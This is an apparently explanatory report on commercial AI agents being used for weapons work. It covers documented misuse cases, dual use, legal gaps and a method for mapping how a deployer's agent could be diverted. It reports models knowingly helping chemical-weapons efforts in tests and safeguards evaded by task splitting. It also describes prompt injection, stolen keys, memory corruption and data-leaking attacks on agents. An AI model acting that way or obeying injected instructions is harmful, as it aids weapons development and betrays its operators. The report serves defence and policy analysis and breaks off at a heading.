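# Commercial AI agents turned to weapons work: which laws apply and how companies can prevent it

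## What it means for a commercial AI agent to be turned to weapons work

An AI agent is a system in which a language model plans and carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser, a code editor or a purchasing account. Companies sell agents for ordinary commercial work, such as writing software, searching the scientific literature, buying parts and planning laboratory experiments. Diversion is the use of such a system on a weapons-related task. The weapon may be chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN), or it may be conventional, which covers everything else, including firearms, missiles, armed drones and bombs. Weapons facilitation is the help an agent gives in designing, programming, targeting, testing or procuring a weapon, whether or not a weapon results.

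Companies have begun to find such work on their own platforms. Anthropic's threat report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes six operations (three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen) whose members used its Claude models to write weapons software, gather intelligence on a foreign weapon or buy goods for defence customers. The report is the company's own account, based on logs that the public cannot inspect.

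### From dangerous answers to cheap labour

The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes countries, distinguishes generative AI, which makes text, images or sound for people to use, from AI agents, which connect to other software and can plan and act without a person stepping in. *From intelligence to agency* (2025), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), gives much the same definition and adds that an agent needs no direct human instruction at every step.

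*The International Security and Military Implications of Agentic AI* (Rickli and Knappe, 2026) lists five functions that make this possible. An agent plans by breaking a goal into subtasks, and reflects by checking whether the plan is working and changing it if not. It also uses tools, works with people or other agents, and remembers earlier inputs and results. The paper treats agency as a matter of degree, so a chatbot with a browser and somewhere to run code is already partly an agent.

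With a chatbot, the main worry is that an answer will contain dangerous information, which gives a filter something specific to detect. But a weapons programme also needs a lot of work that is not secret, such as writing control software, drafting tender documents, comparing prices, chasing suppliers and working out why a test failed. Agents can do this work, and one person can run several of them at once. A weapons cell in Yemen used one Claude instance for coding, another for research and a third for reviewing the code. The other operations Anthropic describes were closer to office work. One actor had Claude help write a technical proposal of more than 200 pages for an anti-torpedo system, then had it act as a hostile reviewer and used the criticism to improve the next draft. Another ran browser agents that collected prices for roughly 40 items per tender.

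Engineering follows the same pattern. In the tests reported in Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026), models wrote flight code for a simulated quadcopter and launched it. They received the flight path, sensor log and onboard camera frames, then rewrote the code and flew again, usually with a limit of twelve launches. People who can do this work have been scarce and expensive to hire. The tests ran only in simulation, and Anthropic expects access to materials and manufacturing equipment to remain an important constraint for now.

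Uplift is how much more a person achieves with an AI system than with other available means. Rickli and Knappe warned in April 2026 that many real applications were still experimental and that agents had proved rather limited. Judging by the cases that Anthropic published in September, that warning now seems out of date for software work, though not for weapons programmes as a whole. In the four development cases, the actors already had the hardware and knew how to use it. The agents gave them the equivalent of extra staff, which is much less than a complete weapons programme.

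### Provider, deployer and user

Most commercial agents involve at least two companies, a provider and a deployer. The provider develops the model and offers access to it. The deployer builds or runs an agent on that model and decides which instructions, tools and permissions the agent gets. The user sets the tasks. For example, if a firm rents a model from a large AI laboratory and uses it to run a purchasing agent that it sells to engineering companies, the laboratory is the provider, the firm is the deployer, and a buyer at an engineering company who asks the agent for three quotes is the user. One company can be both provider and deployer, as Anthropic is when it sells its coding agent, Claude Code, directly to users.

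The EU's AI Act divides the chain a little differently. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes the Act's three roles: the model provider, the system provider that offers the finished application, and the deployer that uses it under its own authority. The firm with the purchasing agent is therefore a system provider, and its engineering customer is the deployer. Anyone reading a contract alongside the Act should check which meaning of "deployer" the contract uses.

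Knowledge and control are divided along this chain. The provider understands the model best and decides when to release a capability and to whom, but it cannot fully anticipate what happens once someone else connects the model to particular tools. The deployer knows the tools and the customers but depends on the provider for information about the model.

Some arrangements leave the provider with even less information about who is using its models and for what. A relay is a reseller or proxy service that passes requests from many hidden customers through its own accounts. Under a zero data retention contract, the provider does not store a customer's requests and answers. Anthropic found a platform that evaded its regional blocks, operated under zero data retention, and served dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists, in countries where the company does not offer its models. Csernatoni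 and Pawlak, writing about cybersecurity, describe an environment in which 17,000 people controlled an average of nearly ninety agents each. They argue that authorship and accountability also become much harder to trace when so few people control so many agents.

### Three routes to diversion

In the simplest case, a user with their own account gives the agent ordinary-looking tasks and disguises who they are, where they are or what the work is for. A common method is task splitting, which means dividing a project into requests that each look harmless. In all six of Anthropic's conventional-weapons cases, the actors used their own accounts, and most used some disguise of this kind.

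An outsider can also take over someone else's agent. The best-known technique is prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in material the agent reads make it act against its operator's wishes. It works because a language model receives its instructions and its reading material as one stream of text and does not reliably tell them apart. The Australian Cyber Security Centre gives the example of a phishing email whose hidden text causes an email-monitoring agent to download malware. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a web page with hidden instructions that led Google's Antigravity coding agent to steal credentials and code and send them out. An outsider can gain similar control by stealing credentials. According to Anthropic, suspected members of an extortion group used one stolen API key, the password with which software calls a model, for about three weeks to attack further organisations.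 These are all cyber cases. A hijacked agent at an aerospace supplier could as easily hand over design files or place an order, but none of the six weapons operations began that way.

Insiders can also misuse access that an employer or client has legitimately given them. For example, an engineer at a drone manufacturer might ask the company's coding agent for changes that none of the company's projects need. The account is genuine, the tools are already connected and the request resembles earlier ones. Gardhouse and colleagues divide the misuse of agents into malicious deployment and hijacking, and mention insiders only in passing. That division is too coarse for anyone who runs an agent inside a company, because the defences differ. An identity check helps against a customer using a false name, but it does little against an employee using their own and nothing against prompt injection, where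 the account holder is innocent. The routes to misuse depend on the system, so someone has to map them for each one.

### Dual use: the flight controller

A flight controller is the small computer and software that keep a drone steady in the air. Many times a second, it reads its motion sensors, estimates the aircraft's tilt and position, and adjusts the motors to bring the aircraft to where it should be. That is the next point of a grid over a field for a survey drone, and the target for a munition. The estimation, the correction for wind and the simulator used for testing can be the same in both. A survey company and a weapons maker could therefore make the same request to stop an aircraft wobbling in a crosswind, and an expert who saw only that code might be unable to tell which of them had sent it. The differences lie elsewhere, in who chooses the destination, what the camera follows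 and whether the aircraft should come back.

Here, dual-use means useful for both civilian and weapons purposes. Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink (2025), in *Addressing the Risks That Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security*, trace the term to the US Office of Technology Assessment in the 1990s, which applied it to technologies behind weapons of mass destruction that also had peaceful purposes. Export-control specialists now use it for anything with both civilian and military uses. Writers on technology and society often also include any harmful secondary use that the makers did not intend, such as political manipulation. A compliance officer and an AI ethicist can therefore mean quite different things when they call an agent dual-use.

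A manufacturer's opposition to the use of its products as weapons does not necessarily prevent it. DJI, the largest maker of commercial drones, has declared its unequivocal opposition to weaponising its products, but armies have used them on a massive scale, most visibly in Ukraine. Boulanin and colleagues concede that this problem predates AI. Ten years ago, Toyota's pick-up trucks became the favourite vehicle of the terrorist organisation ISIS. They see AI as different because it reduces the skill needed to cause some sophisticated harms, lets malicious actors work at a larger scale and may create new ways of doing harm.

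If the company that runs the agent banned all flight software, it would block farmers, surveyors and film crews, but a rule based only on the code would miss a flight controller meant for a munition. The evidence of purpose is in the other files in the project, the customer, the delivery address and earlier requests from the same account.

### Three gaps that look alike

When an AI agent helps with a weapon, this reveals a gap in the rules only if no applicable law covers the conduct. Such gaps sometimes exist, but an omission from one document does not prove one. For example, Gardhouse and colleagues explain that the EU's voluntary code of practice for providers of general-purpose models has a fixed list of risks that providers of the most capable models must always assess: CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. The list omits conventional weapons, but a provider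 may still have to consider them under the code's open-ended part, and other laws may well apply to someone building a missile.

In other cases a rule covers the conduct, but nobody who could enforce the rule can see the conduct. The Russian procurement operation in Anthropic's report is a clear example. In briefings to his director, the actor named the European trade controls, acknowledged that they blocked direct supply and laid out a way round them through a third country. But those briefings were in conversations with Claude, where no customs officer would come across them, and he mostly asked Claude for quote requests, tender documents and supplier searches, which Anthropic calls "individually mundane".

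Technical safeguards can also fail when the rule is clear, as with the ban on making chemical weapons. In February 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 had knowingly supported efforts towards such weapons "in small ways" in certain tests where the models operated a computer, according to Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026). Splitting a task into parts can cause the same kind of failure. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian malware developer, but Anthropic's safeguards were less consistent once he broke the work into smaller sessions. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that content filters and refusals work best against a single harmful request, and much less well when the harm emerges from a long sequence of actions.

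Each gap needs a different fix. Only a legislature or regulator can supply a missing rule. Poor visibility requires records, identity checks and channels through which companies can pass on what they find. Engineers have to fix safeguards that fail. A new criminal offence, for example, would not have changed how the models behaved in the chemical-weapons tests. And a customs officer would not learn what a better classifier (a separate model that scores requests or answers for signs of prohibited use) had found unless the company passed it on.

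### What people disagree about

One view is that existing weapons and export law is enough if governments enforce it. That law applies to conduct and purpose, whatever the tool. It already includes end-use controls, which are export rules that apply because of what somebody will do with an item, even if the item is on no control list. On this view, a buyer who uses an agent to evade these controls is no different from one who employs a clerk to do it, and new duties for AI companies would burden honest firms without stopping the evader. The procurement case partly supports this view, since the man plainly knew which rules he was breaking. But it also shows that enforcement depends on somebody noticing the violation. And it is less clear what existing law requires of a company whose agent did the work without anyone at the company knowing.

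Gardhouse and colleagues want new rules because, in their analysis, the AI Act assumes that systems change little after release and that companies have clearly separate roles, and agents fit neither assumption. Outside evaluators examine a model at set intervals and can miss misuse that happens between evaluations. Deployers, who choose an agent's tools and permissions, have comparatively light obligations. After consulting more than 200 experts, Boulanin and colleagues similarly conclude that industry self-governance will not be sufficient without government intervention and international coordination. Smaller companies told them that dual-use concerns were rarely a top priority. Neither work is chiefly about conventional weapons, so the case for duties aimed specifically at weapons facilitation still needs to be made.

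Others put the provider's safeguards ahead of both. Unlike a court, a classifier can stop a request while it is happening. Providers can also run trusted access programmes, which open sensitive capabilities only to users whose identity and purpose have been checked. Anthropic argues that its evaluations show why measures on the platform are necessary. Gardhouse and colleagues, although interested in new law, agree that model providers have far greater leverage over misuse than deployers. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this argument, and its own threat report contains the best evidence against relying on these safeguards. The operator of the life-sciences platform returned within days of a ban and used more permissive models for prompts that Claude would refuse. A Chinese developer of electronic-warfare software ran a model on his own network alongside Claude.

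Much therefore depends on how long the best models for this work are hosted by providers who can monitor their use. Open-weights models, which anyone can download and run, performed worse in Anthropic's drone tests. Flight code by Kimi K3, an open-weights model, hit a parked, brightly coloured car on 15% of simulated launches, compared with 80% for code by Claude Opus 5. While a gap of that size lasts, a provider's refusal leaves a weapons developer with a worse model. If the gap closes, the developer can do the work equally well on their own computer, and governments will have to catch them by tracking parts purchases, hiring and money transfers.

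## Documented cases, and what they do and do not show

Most public evidence about weapons work with commercial agents comes from Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, which describes operations the company shut down between December 2025 and August 2026. Six concern conventional weapons and five concern biological research. Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable and new, and says they are not typical of misuse on its platform.

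Governments, United Nations panels and outside investigators have usually uncovered weapons programmes from recovered hardware and public sources. An AI provider's staff, by contrast, can read an engineer's requests and drafts during the work, but they cannot see what the engineer builds and often have to infer who the user is.

### Rockets, drones and targeting software

The Yemen case went furthest because it included a launch. A cell in the north of the country was working on a guided rocket, a multi-stage ballistic missile with a planned range of more than 2,000 km, and a family of missiles that included a hypersonic glide vehicle. Its members used Claude Code in place of human software engineers to develop guidance, navigation and control software, which steers and stabilises a vehicle in flight. They hid what the software was for and spread the work over many sessions. Anthropic's safeguards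 blocked many but not all of their requests.

The cell then test-fired a guided rocket. The test appears to have failed, since within hours the members asked Claude to help work out why. Anthropic has no evidence that they fielded a working weapon, but it acknowledges that it saw only part of the programme. The 2,000 km range is therefore only a stated goal. Anthropic banned the accounts and passed information to public and private partners, but by then the cell had built an offline simulation toolkit that works without Claude.

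Anthropic does not say who these people were. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic says Yemen fighters used its AI Claude chatbot* says the Houthis were probably involved, because they control much of northern Yemen. The headline of the Associated Press' *Users in Houthi-Held Yemen Tried to Develop Advanced Weapons With AI* (2026) is more cautious and gives only the users' location. The Houthi link is a reasonable guess, but the Times of Israel offers no evidence for it beyond geography.

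A group in Russia used Claude Code to write and test software for a swarm of explosive drones it was developing to fly into their targets. The software coordinated the swarm, guided each drone in its final approach and gave the order to detonate. Under the design, an onboard model could select targets, including people, and order detonation without human involvement. The group trained its image-recognition software on Ukrainian combat footage and repeatedly used a point in Donetsk Oblast as its demonstration target. It got as far as loading its code onto real circuit boards. Anthropic describes tests in simulation and on development hardware, but no flight of an armed drone.

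Anthropic believes the group was a small freelance team with ties to a regional university, not a state body. Its members claimed funding from the Russian defence ministry and two other Russian funders, but Anthropic could not verify this. Anthropic linked nine accounts to the group. Eight of them had done only ordinary freelance work, so someone reviewing those eight one by one would have found nothing about weapons. Anthropic banned accounts associated with the group, but Claude Code had already been saving its work directly into the group's own project files.

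The other two development cases produced software and documents. In one, a China-based user built a suite of about 16 modules for electronic warfare (detecting, jamming or deceiving an opponent's radar and communications). The suite analysed radars, missile sites and command posts, ranked them as targets and assigned jamming aircraft to them over several days. The user produced 12 versions with Claude's chat, coding and agent tools. Anthropic found links between him and Chinese research institutions, including the army's Academy of Military Sciences, and assesses that he was a defence researcher.

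Midway through the project, the user changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan, including a command bunker, major air bases and air-defence batteries. That choice is better evidence of his purpose than any of the code. Anthropic does not report that a military unit adopted the software. It banned the linked accounts, but the user had also connected the software to a model running on his own network, which Anthropic could not block.

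The second Chinese project was the anti-torpedo system with the 200-page proposal. The user claimed to be an equipment manufacturer in the US defence sector, but Anthropic thinks he was associated with a Chinese defence manufacturer that hoped to supply the Chinese navy. It could not tie him to a particular organisation. Besides the proposal, Claude drafted a specification for the system's fire control (the part that aims and times the response to a torpedo), wrote parts of the software and compared the design with US systems using public information. The specification was meant to win a manufacturer's approval before certification and operational testing. As far as Anthropic has described it, the project was still at the approval stage when Anthropic banned the user's account.

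### Buying parts and studying a rival's weapon

Neither of the remaining two cases involved designing a weapon. The Russian procurement operation centred on a man who called himself a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau. He wanted several thousand space-grade solar wafers, oxygen systems for aircrew, encryption and computer systems, and German-made magnetic sensors, which he said were for biomedical work. He also secured a contract to build a hospital for a unit of the Russian National Guard.

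The list is mixed, and at least one item, the hospital, is not a weapon. The man cited contracts with Russian government and defence customers for some orders, but Anthropic could not confirm the final customer for others. One order was apparently in transit, because he had Claude draft a message changing the recipient of goods he described as already shipped. Anthropic does not establish that any controlled part reached a weapons factory. The man explained the scheme in his own briefings, so the case is good evidence of an attempt to evade export controls, but it is weaker evidence of what the goods were for. Anthropic banned the account and added monitoring to catch attempts to open new ones.

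The last case concerns directed-energy weapons, which damage targets with microwaves or other beams instead of projectiles. A China-based user described himself as a defence intelligence writer and editor who led a team of three. Over dozens of sessions, he had Claude gather public information on these weapons. One was a vehicle-mounted microwave weapon for use against drone swarms, made public only days earlier. He tried to identify one component and its supplier so that the weapon could be copied and countered. Claude also helped compile a 23-page report on a foreign military's microwave programmes.

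A journalist or a think-tank analyst might ask many of the same questions. Anthropic is suspicious because the intended readers were senior party, military or state security officials, and because it regards the methods as typical of a state intelligence service. It does not say whether the user identified the right supplier before it banned him.

The count of six depends partly on how Anthropic sorts its cases. Its surveillance chapter includes a user linked to Iran who had Claude compile targeting handbooks on US naval forces from public data, with ship positions and a personnel roster. Weapons facilitation includes help with targeting, so this is a seventh case. The cyber chapter describes a Russian espionage group that stole the complete software development kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days reverse-engineering it. Anyone who checks only the weapons sections of provider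 reports will miss cases like these.

### The biological research

The purpose of a guided rocket is clear once the project is identified, but nobody outside the laboratories knows the purpose of the work in the five biology cases. Anthropic withholds the names of the institutions and countries, describes the people as working scientists and says it is not claiming that they intended harm.

| Research | What Claude did | What the safeguards did |
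|---|---|---|
| Chikungunya virus, at a military research institute | Edited later research documents | Blocked the original grant application, but not the later editing |
| Bird flu and how it adapts to mammals | Helped plan studies, analyse data and edit text over several weeks | Confined the researcher to Anthropic's weakest class of models |
| Orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox | Drafted a complete grant application in about an hour | Did not block it, given its dual-use nature and its focus on weakening the virus |
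| Venom toxins, with painkillers and other medicines as the stated goal | Helped build a catalogue of toxins and software to optimise them | Allowed most of the work, by design |
| Redesign of toxins under a national research programme | Assisted several projects and co-wrote progress reports | Allowed most of the work, by design |

The chikungunya application proposed gain-of-function research, which alters an organism to give it new or stronger properties. Such work can help with vaccines and treatments, but it can also make a virus more dangerous. The application suggested that civilian researchers were behind the project, but a military institute was to carry it out. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) reports that Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told The New York Times that the company did not know whether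 anyone meant to turn the research into a weapon. He still found it concerning that a military institution was doing gain-of-function research.

Anthropic also points to how hard the scientists worked to reach its models. But a hidden location is weak evidence of a weapons purpose, because the scientists were in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude, and anyone there who wants to use it has to disguise where they are, even to study crop diseases. When Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions, it found roughly 35 separate research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The researcher in the fifth case did something more suspicious, telling Claude to keep the identity of a bacterial toxin and some viral proteins vague in progress reports. That could still be innocent, since scientists often guard unpublished results.

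Scientists may not know whether their own work is meant for weapons. Anthropic cites Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers. Most believed they were doing basic or defensive research because nobody had told them the programme's overall aim. An honest statement of purpose from a researcher would not have settled the question then, and it might not today.

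Claude's help varied a good deal between cases. Anthropic judges that the help in the bird flu case was mainly clerical, partly because the two models involved cannot do expert-level biology. For the orthopoxvirus application, Claude Opus 5 supplied the central hypothesis, experimental design, statistical plans and fallback strategies, which is closer to what a scientific co-author does. However, the output was a funding application rather than an experiment.

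Anthropic's biological classifier did not block the toxin work because the company had built it to keep novices away from known weapons with catastrophic potential, and these were specialists studying new compounds. The company uses this to argue for trusted access programmes. It takes the five cases as evidence that state-linked researchers in sensitive fields routinely get round its access controls, not as a sign that Claude is bringing a biological attack closer.

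### Skilled people looking for extra hands

The people in all eleven cases appear to have had some relevant knowledge before they used Claude. The rocket builders had a rocket, the procurement manager had customers, and the virologists had laboratories or plans to use them. They used Claude for programming, bid writing, purchasing, analysis or research assistance. OpenAI described a similar pattern in the misuse of its own models, writing in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) that bad actors "bolt AI onto old playbooks to move faster", without gaining new offensive capability from the models.

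The documented cases do not establish how much faster the agents made the work. Anthropic says that Claude shortened the anti-torpedo project's timeline, but gives no estimate of how long the work would otherwise have taken. The hour spent on the orthopoxvirus application is one of the few firm figures, and it also lacks a comparison. The cases can show that skilled people found an agent worth the trouble of evading a ban, but measuring how much it helped them requires controlled tests.

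In *Using AI for Weapons Development* (2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier says he expects more cases like the one in Yemen because AI spreads expertise and capability. One reader commented under the post that undergraduates build similar flight-control systems as group projects, and that nobody needs AI for this when so much open-source code exists. A blog comment is weak evidence, but the point has some force because the Yemen cell began with an open-source autopilot. However, a student group has several trained people and time to learn, while the cell was using Claude in place of such people. The cell also had much larger missiles in mind than a student rocket.

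A filter designed to catch beginners asking alarming questions would have missed most of this work, because the requests were competent and came from people who knew their field. Companies running commercial agents therefore have reason to worry about expert users as well as beginners.

### What other companies have disclosed

OpenAI also publishes regular threat reports, but its 2026 disclosures mostly concern other kinds of misuse. Help Net Security's *Fraudsters integrate ChatGPT into global scam campaigns* (2026) highlights romance scams, fake law firms, influence campaigns and harassment from the February report. In June, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) described two groups of accounts that spread political messages. OpenAI's August disclosure, *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), is about a fake think tank.

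*Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation into users who asked ChatGPT how to make poisons and biological weapons. The Journal's sources included current and former employees of the big AI laboratories. OpenAI told the newspaper that most of the questions concerned poisons. According to Mediafax's *WSJ*, a Romanian summary of the investigation, OpenAI banned the accounts but did not alert the authorities. Users put similar questions to Claude, Gemini and Grok, and people familiar with the exchanges could not tell whether they were real attempts or tests of the chatbots.

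These were questions to a chatbot, so they reveal little about agents working on a long project. They show that a provider may know of weapons-related misuse well before the public can read a case study. Anthropic says that, to its knowledge, no private company had previously published evidence of possible misuse of its platform for biological weapons development. Anthropic's list may therefore be longer because the company looked harder or published more of what it found, so its length does not establish that weapons developers prefer Claude.

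Google's public reporting is mainly about cyber attacks. The February edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes attackers using AI for reconnaissance, for deceiving their targets and for writing malware. The May edition reports attackers using AI on an industrial scale. The closest parallel to weapons work is in The Cipher Brief, whose account of how adversaries use Gemini mentions Iranian actors researching military and government organisations they were targeting. That is intelligence gathering for an attack, and the passage does not connect it to a weapon.

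### How far to trust one company's account

The press coverage adds little independent confirmation. The Next Web and The Times of Israel retell Anthropic's findings with some context and interviews, but they have not inspected the logs. Combs's *AI has been misused for biological weapons research, surveillance and cyber attacks* quotes an X user who complained that Anthropic "says more stuff that cannot be verified" and that the media repeat it. It also mentions a wider accusation that AI companies spread panic to show how powerful their models are.

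The complaint about verification is correct, and in the biology cases outsiders do not even know which institutions to ask. Some of Anthropic's information about its users also comes from what they typed, and they had reasons to lie. The anti-torpedo user's claim to belong to the US defence sector is one example, and the Russian team's boasts about its funding may be another.

However, much of the report is embarrassing for Anthropic. The company admits that its safeguards failed to block part of a missile programme's software work and that people it had banned came back. Companies seldom invent such failures. The accusation of panic-mongering weakens this argument a little, because alarming cases can also advertise a model's power and support Anthropic's policy proposals. The descriptions of what users asked Claude to do are probably sound, since the company has the records. Its judgements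 about who the users worked for and how much the work achieved in practice deserve less confidence.

Two outside sources support parts of this account. Anthropic notes that Microsoft's threat analysts published a report in July 2026 on how the Russian group in the drone-software theft stole data and delivered malware. That report helps confirm the group's method, but not Claude's part in the operation. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, covertly tested Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini in spring 2026 and bypassed the safeguards of all four to obtain workable attack plans (*Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans*, 2026). A customs seizure, a prosecution, recovered rocket parts or another provider's logs could better confirm the weapons cases.

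A set of notable cases would not show how common the problem is, even if every case were accurate. Anthropic does not say how many accounts it examined for weapons work, how many alarms proved false or how many similar projects it left out. The cases it finds also depend on where it looks. Nearly all the users in these cases were in countries that Anthropic does not serve, which gives the company a reason to investigate and an easy ground for a ban. A registered engineering firm with a plausible civilian product, in a country that Anthropic does serve, would attract much less attention. This may partly explain why China and Russia are prominent in the cases.

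A single provider also sees only part of an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) observes that threat activity seldom stays on one platform and sometimes involves several AI models. The Chinese electronic-warfare developer fits that description. After a ban, the provider may lose sight of the project altogether. Anthropic's report describes no fielded weapon, which is good news, but that finding covers only the period in which the company could watch. The cases also involve only Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, not the more powerful Fable or Mythos class, so they are a poor guide to what the strongest models could contribute.

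The cases are mainly evidence about users who hide their purpose, identity or location. Neither the weapons chapter nor the biology chapter contains a case in which an outsider hijacked somebody else's agent or an insider misused an employer's system. The Moscow procurement manager comes closest to an insider, but he briefed his director on the work, which was part of his job. An employer would also be far more likely than Anthropic to notice an insider. The absence of such cases from a provider's report is therefore no reason for a company to ignore hijacking or insiders when it assesses how someone could divert its own agent.

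## How to map the ways a particular system could be diverted

Software security teams usually begin with a threat model, a description of who might attack a system, what they can do and what they want. A map of diversion routes is a threat model that also covers what each part of the system could contribute to a weapon. *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (Rescorla, 2026) gives two reasons why threat modeling is harder for AI systems: many parties who have no reason to trust one another can affect the result, and even the designers cannot reliably predict what a model will do.

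An ordinary security review is unlikely to catch a customer who lies about why he wants a pump. *AgentLens* (2026), which proposes a method for auditing agents before launch, has the auditor look for violations such as tool misuse, unexpected code execution and abuse of privileges. If the customer asks for a quote and the agent gives him one, none of these violations has occurred, so the auditor will find nothing wrong.

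To make the map, the company lists what the agent can do and who or what can instruct it. It then matches both lists against the stages of weapons work and rates each match. For example, an invented distributor sells pumps, valves, motors and sensors to factories, and its purchasing agent runs on a rented model. Customers tell the agent what they need, and the distributor's own buyers use it to restock. Real companies already use AI in this way. *Agentic AI Security* (Chhabra, Datta and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at the US manufacturer Toro that analyses tariffs and commodity prices and recommends purchases, which staff only have to accept.

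### What the agent can read, write, buy and operate

The inventory should come from the agent's actual settings, because an agent described only as one that "gets quotes" may have an account that can also approve payments. *AgentLens* assumes that the auditor has the source code, configuration files, prompts, tool definitions, connections to other software, permission settings and guardrails. *SoK* (2026), a survey of the ways to attack agents, lists the common tools: web browsing, code execution, files and databases, messages to other agents, and outside services such as mail, payments and cloud computing. A company can check which of these its agent has.

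Some companies will first have to find their agents. Companies often do not realise that agents are running on their systems, according to Keren Katz, who co-leads the list of top risks for agents at OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance (OWASP, 2025).

The distributor's agent reads supplier websites, incoming email, order histories and drawings that customers upload. One customer makes aircraft parts, and some of its drawings are export-controlled. The agent writes quotes, emails and purchase orders, and can spend up to €5,000 on an order without approval. It also operates the warehouse system, which lets it release goods and change delivery addresses.

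The inventory should also include the agent's memory. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) notes that agents keep memories, partial plans and the results of earlier tool use. If the distributor's agent has stored details from a controlled drawing, it may still be able to use them after losing access to the folder that holds the drawing.

For each action, the company should record whether a person approves it first and whether anyone can undo it. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) warn in *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* that agents may open files, run code or move money before a human reviewer steps in. The distributor can withdraw a mistaken quote but may never recover a valve that has left the country.

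### Who and what can instruct it

The list has to include everything the agent reads, as well as the people with logins. Rescorla argues that any third-party input makes an agent's behaviour untrustworthy, and that the current best practice is to assume the model will misbehave and limit the damage. For the distributor, the list includes suppliers' catalogues and emails, customers, buyers, the model provider and the employee who writes the agent's standing instructions.

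The list should also include the tools. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that a tool can send instructions back to the model, and that attackers publish malicious tools under names similar to those of real ones. Customers may also be able to affect one another through the agent. If they can all add notes to the distributor's parts database, one customer's note could influence the agent while it serves another.

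An account may also not correspond to one person. According to Anthropic, the account behind the orthopoxvirus grant application belonged to a relay with more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. The Iranian malware developer spread his work over free accounts in 16 organisations, each with a single operator. The distributor should therefore ask who could be behind an account and which accounts could belong to the same person.

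### What each kind of actor needs

A deceptive user doing engineering work usually needs useful answers over many sessions. The Yemen cell came back to Claude after its failed launch, and the bird flu researcher exchanged thousands of messages with it. Long use is much less necessary for paperwork or purchasing. The orthopoxvirus application took only about an hour, and a deceptive customer of the distributor might need just one good quote.

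A hijacker who hides instructions in a supplier's PDF does not normally see the agent's replies. They have to make the agent send them any information they want, and each further exchange is another chance to fail or be caught. A hijacker therefore has more reason to try a single action of lasting value, such as sending out a controlled drawing or redirecting an order, than a long design project.

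The evidence on theft fits this reasoning. Chhabra and colleagues describe EchoLeak, a 2025 attack in which specially written emails could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant leak sensitive data without the user doing anything. Weapons developers want the kind of data such an attack could take. The Russian espionage group that stole the drone vision software also copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components. From the stolen software, it worked out the product's parts list, its suppliers and details of an unannounced model. A purchasing agent may hold the same sort of information. But the group got in mainly by phishing, so the case is evidence that spies want this information, but it doesn't show that they hijacked agents to get it.

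The evidence for redirected orders is weaker. The Australian Cyber Security Centre describes a hypothetical purchasing agent with broad access to finance, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a low-risk tool connected to the agent, then changes contracts and approves payments. The Moscow procurement manager did have Claude draft a real change of recipient, but he was using his own account.

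Hijackers could arguably do more. Chhabra and colleagues describe attacks that corrupt an agent's memory, so that it keeps acting on false information in later sessions, and others that gain lasting control of agents that operate a computer. A hijacker with that much control might manage a longer project. But anyone who only wants engineering help can much more easily open an account under a false name or download an open-weights model. The distributor should put theft and redirection at the top of its list of hijacking routes, without assuming that a hijacker can act only once.

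An insider passes identity checks and knows what a normal order looks like. The agent may also let insiders do things their own logins don't allow. In another of the Australian Cyber Security Centre's invented scenarios, an employee outside the IT group asks an update agent to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its own permissions allow it. At the distributor, a warehouse clerk who cannot open the aircraft drawings might ask the agent for them. The distributor can at least check an odd request against its real projects and customers.

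Someone who steals an access key looks like the customer it belongs to. Unlike a hijacker, a key thief receives the replies and can run a long project until somebody cancels the key. The extortion group in Anthropic's report used its stolen key for weeks, and one operator went on developing a shop for stolen card details, apparently with the same access. A thief can do more with a key to the distributor's agent than with a key to the model alone, because the agent also gives access to the distributor's suppliers, files and warehouse.

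### Matching the lists to weapons work

The company can now go through the stages of weapons work: design, software, targeting information, procurement and test analysis. At each stage, it asks what the agent could contribute and which of these actors could get it to do so.

The distributor's agent could most obviously be diverted to procurement. It could also help with design, because it can recommend a pump that survives corrosive liquids or a motor light enough for an aircraft. Its use for test analysis is easier to miss. Customers send photographs of broken parts and ask why they failed, and somebody testing a weapon could do the same.

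The order histories could provide targeting information, since they record which defence sites buy which parts and where deliveries go. Anthropic argues that much of what protects people and facilities from targeting is the effort needed to analyse the available data, rather than secrecy. In one of its tests, models had to link simulated social media accounts that belonged to the same person. A typical file was about 37,000 words long, which would take an analyst roughly two and a half hours just to read. Claude Mythos Preview, one of the company's strongest models, finished its assessment in about 11 minutes. Order records are a different kind of data, but the distributor can no longer assume that its archive is safe because nobody has time to go through it.

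A map that covers only CBRN weapons would leave out conventional weapons, the best-documented part of the problem. The distributor, for example, would check its corrosion-resistant pumps but overlook the motors and sensors that could go into a drone. Many companies will be inclined to map this narrowly, especially if they borrow the fixed list of risks in the EU's code of practice.

The row for the software stage is empty for now because the distributor's agent cannot write or run code. The company should keep the row, since a new tool could let the agent do either.

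### When the agent can move or make things

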